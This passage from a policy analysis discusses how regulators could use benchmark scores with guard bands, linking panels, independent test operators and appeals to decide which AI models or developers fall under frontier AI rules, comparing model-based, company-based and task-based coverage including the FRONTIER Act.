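A guard band is a margin around the cut score within which the score alone does not decide. Suppose again that the line is at 775 on CAISI's scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score has a standard error of about 14 points, and one change of test with a linking error of 20 points raises the total to 24.6. To be 95% sure in one direction, the regulator multiplies that by 1.645:

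guard band = 1.645 × 24.6 ≈ 40 points

If the regulator has to prove that a model is above the line, the rule can cover only models that score about 815 or more. If developers have to prove that their models are below the line, the rule covers every model that scores more than about 735.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 800, and GPT-5.4 mini, at 749, both fall between those two scores. GPT-5.4 mini also has a larger standard error, which widens its band to about 51 points on either side, from 724 to 826. The rule therefore covers neither model if the regulator has the burden of proof, and both if the developers do. Who has the burden makes no difference for Opus 4.6, at 999, or GPT-5.5, at 1260.

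The next table shows the chance that the rule covers a model, for different true positions of the model, assuming a standard error of 24.6 points.

| True position | Regulator must prove it is above | Measured score is final | Developer must prove it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 points above the line | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 40 points above | 50% | 95% | over 99% |
| Exactly at the line | 5% | 50% | 95% |
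| 40 points below | under 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 81 points below | under 1% | under 1% | 5% |

A guard band still leaves a sharp edge, where a model at 814 and one at 816 get different treatment, but it changes which mistake is likely there. With the burden on the regulator, the rule misses half of the models that are truly 40 points above the line and reliably catches only those about 81 points or more above it. A gain of 81 points would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 61%, and it represents about six weeks of progress at the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lawmakers could probably accept that gap in a general transparency rule, but perhaps not in a rule about help with biological weapons.

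The band also widens with each change of test. If each change adds an independent error of 20 points, the band reaches about 70 points after four changes and 101 after nine.

When the regulator has the burden of proof, developers benefit from imprecise measurement. A company could limit access to its model so that the regulator's estimate has a wide margin of error, and the model could then escape coverage despite a fairly high score. The law should therefore set a minimum precision for the tests and shift the burden to any developer that prevents the regulator from reaching it.

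Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the duty. A regulator should have to prove that a model is above the line before it blocks a release or orders an expensive audit. For a light duty, such as reporting serious accidents, the developer could reasonably have to show that its model is below the line. Developers of models inside the band could report accidents while the regulator gathers more evidence.

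### How should the regulator run the tests?

The regulator can narrow the band by changing tests less often. A statute or regulation could freeze one edition of the scale, including its tasks, weights and formula, for two years. The scale would then change twice in four and a half years, compared with nine times under the six-month reviews that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for the EU. In the running example, this would narrow the band from 101 points to about 52. Two years is practical for a fixed reference, which can keep using a saturated test, but a moving reference would need shorter editions.

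Developers also need notice of a new edition of the scale. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill on the largest AI developers, a change to the bill's thresholds would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to duties that arise later. The same rule would suit a new edition of the scale.

To link tests, Costa recommends a panel of anchor models deliberately chosen from different families and across the old test's range of scores, along with a standing group of open-weight models that testers run repeatedly. Open weights matter because a regulator can keep its own copy of an open model, while a company can withdraw a closed one. For example, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, but it had to choose between two numerical formats of the model. A panel's records should therefore identify the exact files and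 settings.

The panel's size affects the linking error. In the simplest case, a new edition raises or lowers all scores by the same amount on average, and individual models differ somewhat from that average:

linking error = spread of the individual changes ÷ √(number of unrelated models)

If the changes have a standard deviation of 60 points, a panel of nine unrelated models gives a linking error of 20 points, and a panel of 30 gives about 11. The larger panel would narrow DeepSeek V4 Pro's band from 40 points to 30. Thirty models from ten families would help less, so it might be sensible to limit the panel to two models per family and have at least ten of the 30 within 100 points of the line.

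Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by several months, so a panel of this kind suits a fixed line better than one that moves with the leading models. For a moving line, the regulator would need developers to agree to keep some closed models available. It would also have to collect many results itself. Costa's audit of 62 systems included 35 open-weight models, none of which had a result for METR's time horizon.

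Each edition of the test needs fresh held-out tasks, some of them kept back to link it to the next edition. The regulator should fix how much text a model may use on each task. CAISI allowed one million "weighted tokens", a measure of the text a model reads and writes, on PortBench and its main hacking test, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. A company that compared its own launch results with the legal line could therefore misjudge which side its model is on. A second run at ten times the budget would show whether a model falls below the line only because the regulator stopped it early.

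The regulator should publish each score's standard error and how much of it comes from the tasks, the scale and the link, so that developers can check the width of the band.

### Who runs the tests, and who hears appeals?

The organisation that runs the tests should be independent of the developers. The FRONTIER Act has useful rules for auditors, which forbid a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbid fees that depend on the result. For the largest companies, the bill also creates licensed "independent verification organizations", which would lose their licences if technology made their methods obsolete.

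Under that system, the Foundation for American Innovation explains, each of the largest developers would hire a licensed organisation of its choice, and those organisations would propose their own benchmarks when they apply for a licence. That may work for reviewing a safety plan, but it would suit a coverage test badly, because a developer near the legal line could choose the organisation whose benchmarks were most likely to keep its model below it. A coverage test needs either a single operator or several operators that use the same secret edition of the test.

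Appeals have to be much faster than the IQ cases, some of which lasted years. According to Lawfare, members of self-regulatory organisations, industry bodies whose rules bind their members by law, can appeal first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The FRONTIER Act has a quicker procedure for emergency orders against dangerous models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce has to justify the order, and then go to court. An appeal against coverage could work the same way.

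The developer would also need a way to check the marking without making the test public. Under the bill, developers can require auditors to read sensitive material at the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. A test operator could impose the same conditions on an independent expert who examines disputed tasks for the developer. If the appeal leads to a retest, the operator should average the new score with the old one. Otherwise developers could keep appealing until they got a low score by chance.

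### What would the testing cost?

Running the tests would cost little compared with building the models. CAISI's hacking test has 285 tasks and its version of SWE-Bench Verified has 489. Running both on DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $1,850 if the model used its whole token budget on every task and every token were billed at the output price of $3.48 per million. At that price, testing thirty panel models would cost about $55,000, or at most $550,000 with token budgets ten times as large.

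These figures leave out staff costs, the other benchmarks and any models with higher prices. Writing and checking new secret tasks would probably cost more than running them. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to fund a public register, and a regulator could fund testing the same way without charging small developers.

### Covering companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers. Its sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. A company knows its budget before it trains a model, so its duties can start early. Because the threshold is based on spending, nobody has to equate scores from different benchmarks.

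One argument for covering companies rather than individual models is that the leading companies change more slowly than the technology. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A rule that covered OpenAI as a company would still have applied to o1-mini.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that no single model creates. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, or have two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent and a weaker model that can explain how to make a biological weapon. Company-based rules can also avoid arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company can report on all its models at regular intervals.

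A developer might try to evade such a rule by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. How the rule defines related companies still matters. A draft statute by Ball counts companies as related if one controls the other "directly or indirectly", and treats a 25% voting stake as control. The FRONTIER Act also adds up the spending of affiliates, but its definition mentions only control through an intermediary, so a literal reader could argue that a directly owned subsidiary does not count.

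The greater problem is that a spending threshold would miss a capable model from a company that spends too little. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread well behind the frontier. This could matter soon. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, yet its developer, Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a similar case. They add that ordinary measures of company size can also catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would mostly avoid catching those firms.

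### The FRONTIER Act's mixed approach

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it in September as pending before House committees. The bill combines a compute threshold with tests of company size:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
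| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Safety framework, registration and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

An earlier draft, part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, defined large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The new test, based on research spending, covers a well-funded laboratory that has few customers. Representative Scott Franklin says in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that tying coverage to research spending lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape.

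Although the tiers describe companies, most of the duties still concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the country's largest developer released a distilled model that matched last year's leader but took only 10^25 operations to train, the developer's safety framework would not have to cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based partly on models keeps some of the drawbacks of regulating models.

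The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, and requires a review at least every two years of whether an increase is justified. Increases would exempt developers whose models present no catastrophic risk, but the department could not respond as capable models come to need less compute each year. States could not easily fill the gap either, because the bill would bar them from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, whether a performance score or anything else triggered those duties.

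Company-based coverage is still better for duties such as security and internal governance, which concern the whole company. A linked score would be most useful as a supplement, to find capable models from developers that spend too little to be covered.

### Testing for one danger at a time

A rule can avoid most equating if it defines the legal level by a task instead of by comparison with Alder. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of American law, which limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million regardless of how much lead other products contain.

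An AI version might use a benchmark like ExploitBench, whose tasks are based on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. CAISI counted the tasks on which Kimi K3 reached each milestone on the way to a working attack. A law could cover any model that gets from a known flaw to running its own code on, say, a quarter of the tasks. A security specialist could explain that level to a judge more easily than a score of 775.

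The regulator would still have to replace tasks as their solutions leaked and show that the new tasks were equally hard. That is a linking problem, but a milder one, because the old and new tasks measure much the same ability.

Tests of this kind miss dangers that nobody knows how to measure. CAISI's private biology test, for example, records whether a model answers sensitive questions and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are right, so it can reveal weak safeguards without showing that the model could help anyone make a weapon. Researchers also disagree about how to measure a tendency to deceive, and a test of one model can miss a danger that comes from two models working together.

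Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if discovering a dangerous ability brings legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for it or tell anyone. An independent operator would weaken this incentive, because coverage would depend on the operator's tests and not on the developer's own research, but it would not remove it, since the developer often knows best where to look.

### Small developers and old abilities

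An exemption for small companies is easy to administer, but the rule then misses every dangerous model from an exempt developer, no matter how clear its score is. Michigan's proposed H.B. 4668 uses a narrower exemption. According to CSIS, it would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models over the previous year. This would include a fairly cheap model from a developer that spends heavily, but not a university's only model. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, because its reported cost of $6 million left out much of the work behind it.

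Giving small developers lighter duties would work better than exempting them completely. If a small company's model scored above the guard band, the rule could require the company to publish a short safety report and report serious accidents, and the regulator could pay for the testing. Penalties would also have to reflect the company's size. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, and 105 days of fines at the maximum would equal Z.ai's entire 2025 revenue.

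People who fine-tune a model need some protection too. The rule could leave all duties with the original developer unless the modified version outscored the original by more than the margin of error for the difference between their scores.

The law could end the duties attached to each capability level after three years unless the regulator published new reasons to keep them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final emergency order similarly lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding. Compared with automatic renewal, automatic expiry misses more models that the rule should cover but covers fewer models needlessly.

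For a general score, expiry is the better default, because many models will have reached the old level by the expiry date. For a dangerous ability, the duties should continue until the regulator finds that defences are adequate, for instance that users now receive security fixes before a model can turn them into attacks. The regulator could also end the duties one at a time, lifting the requirement to keep weights secret well before the requirement to report accidents.
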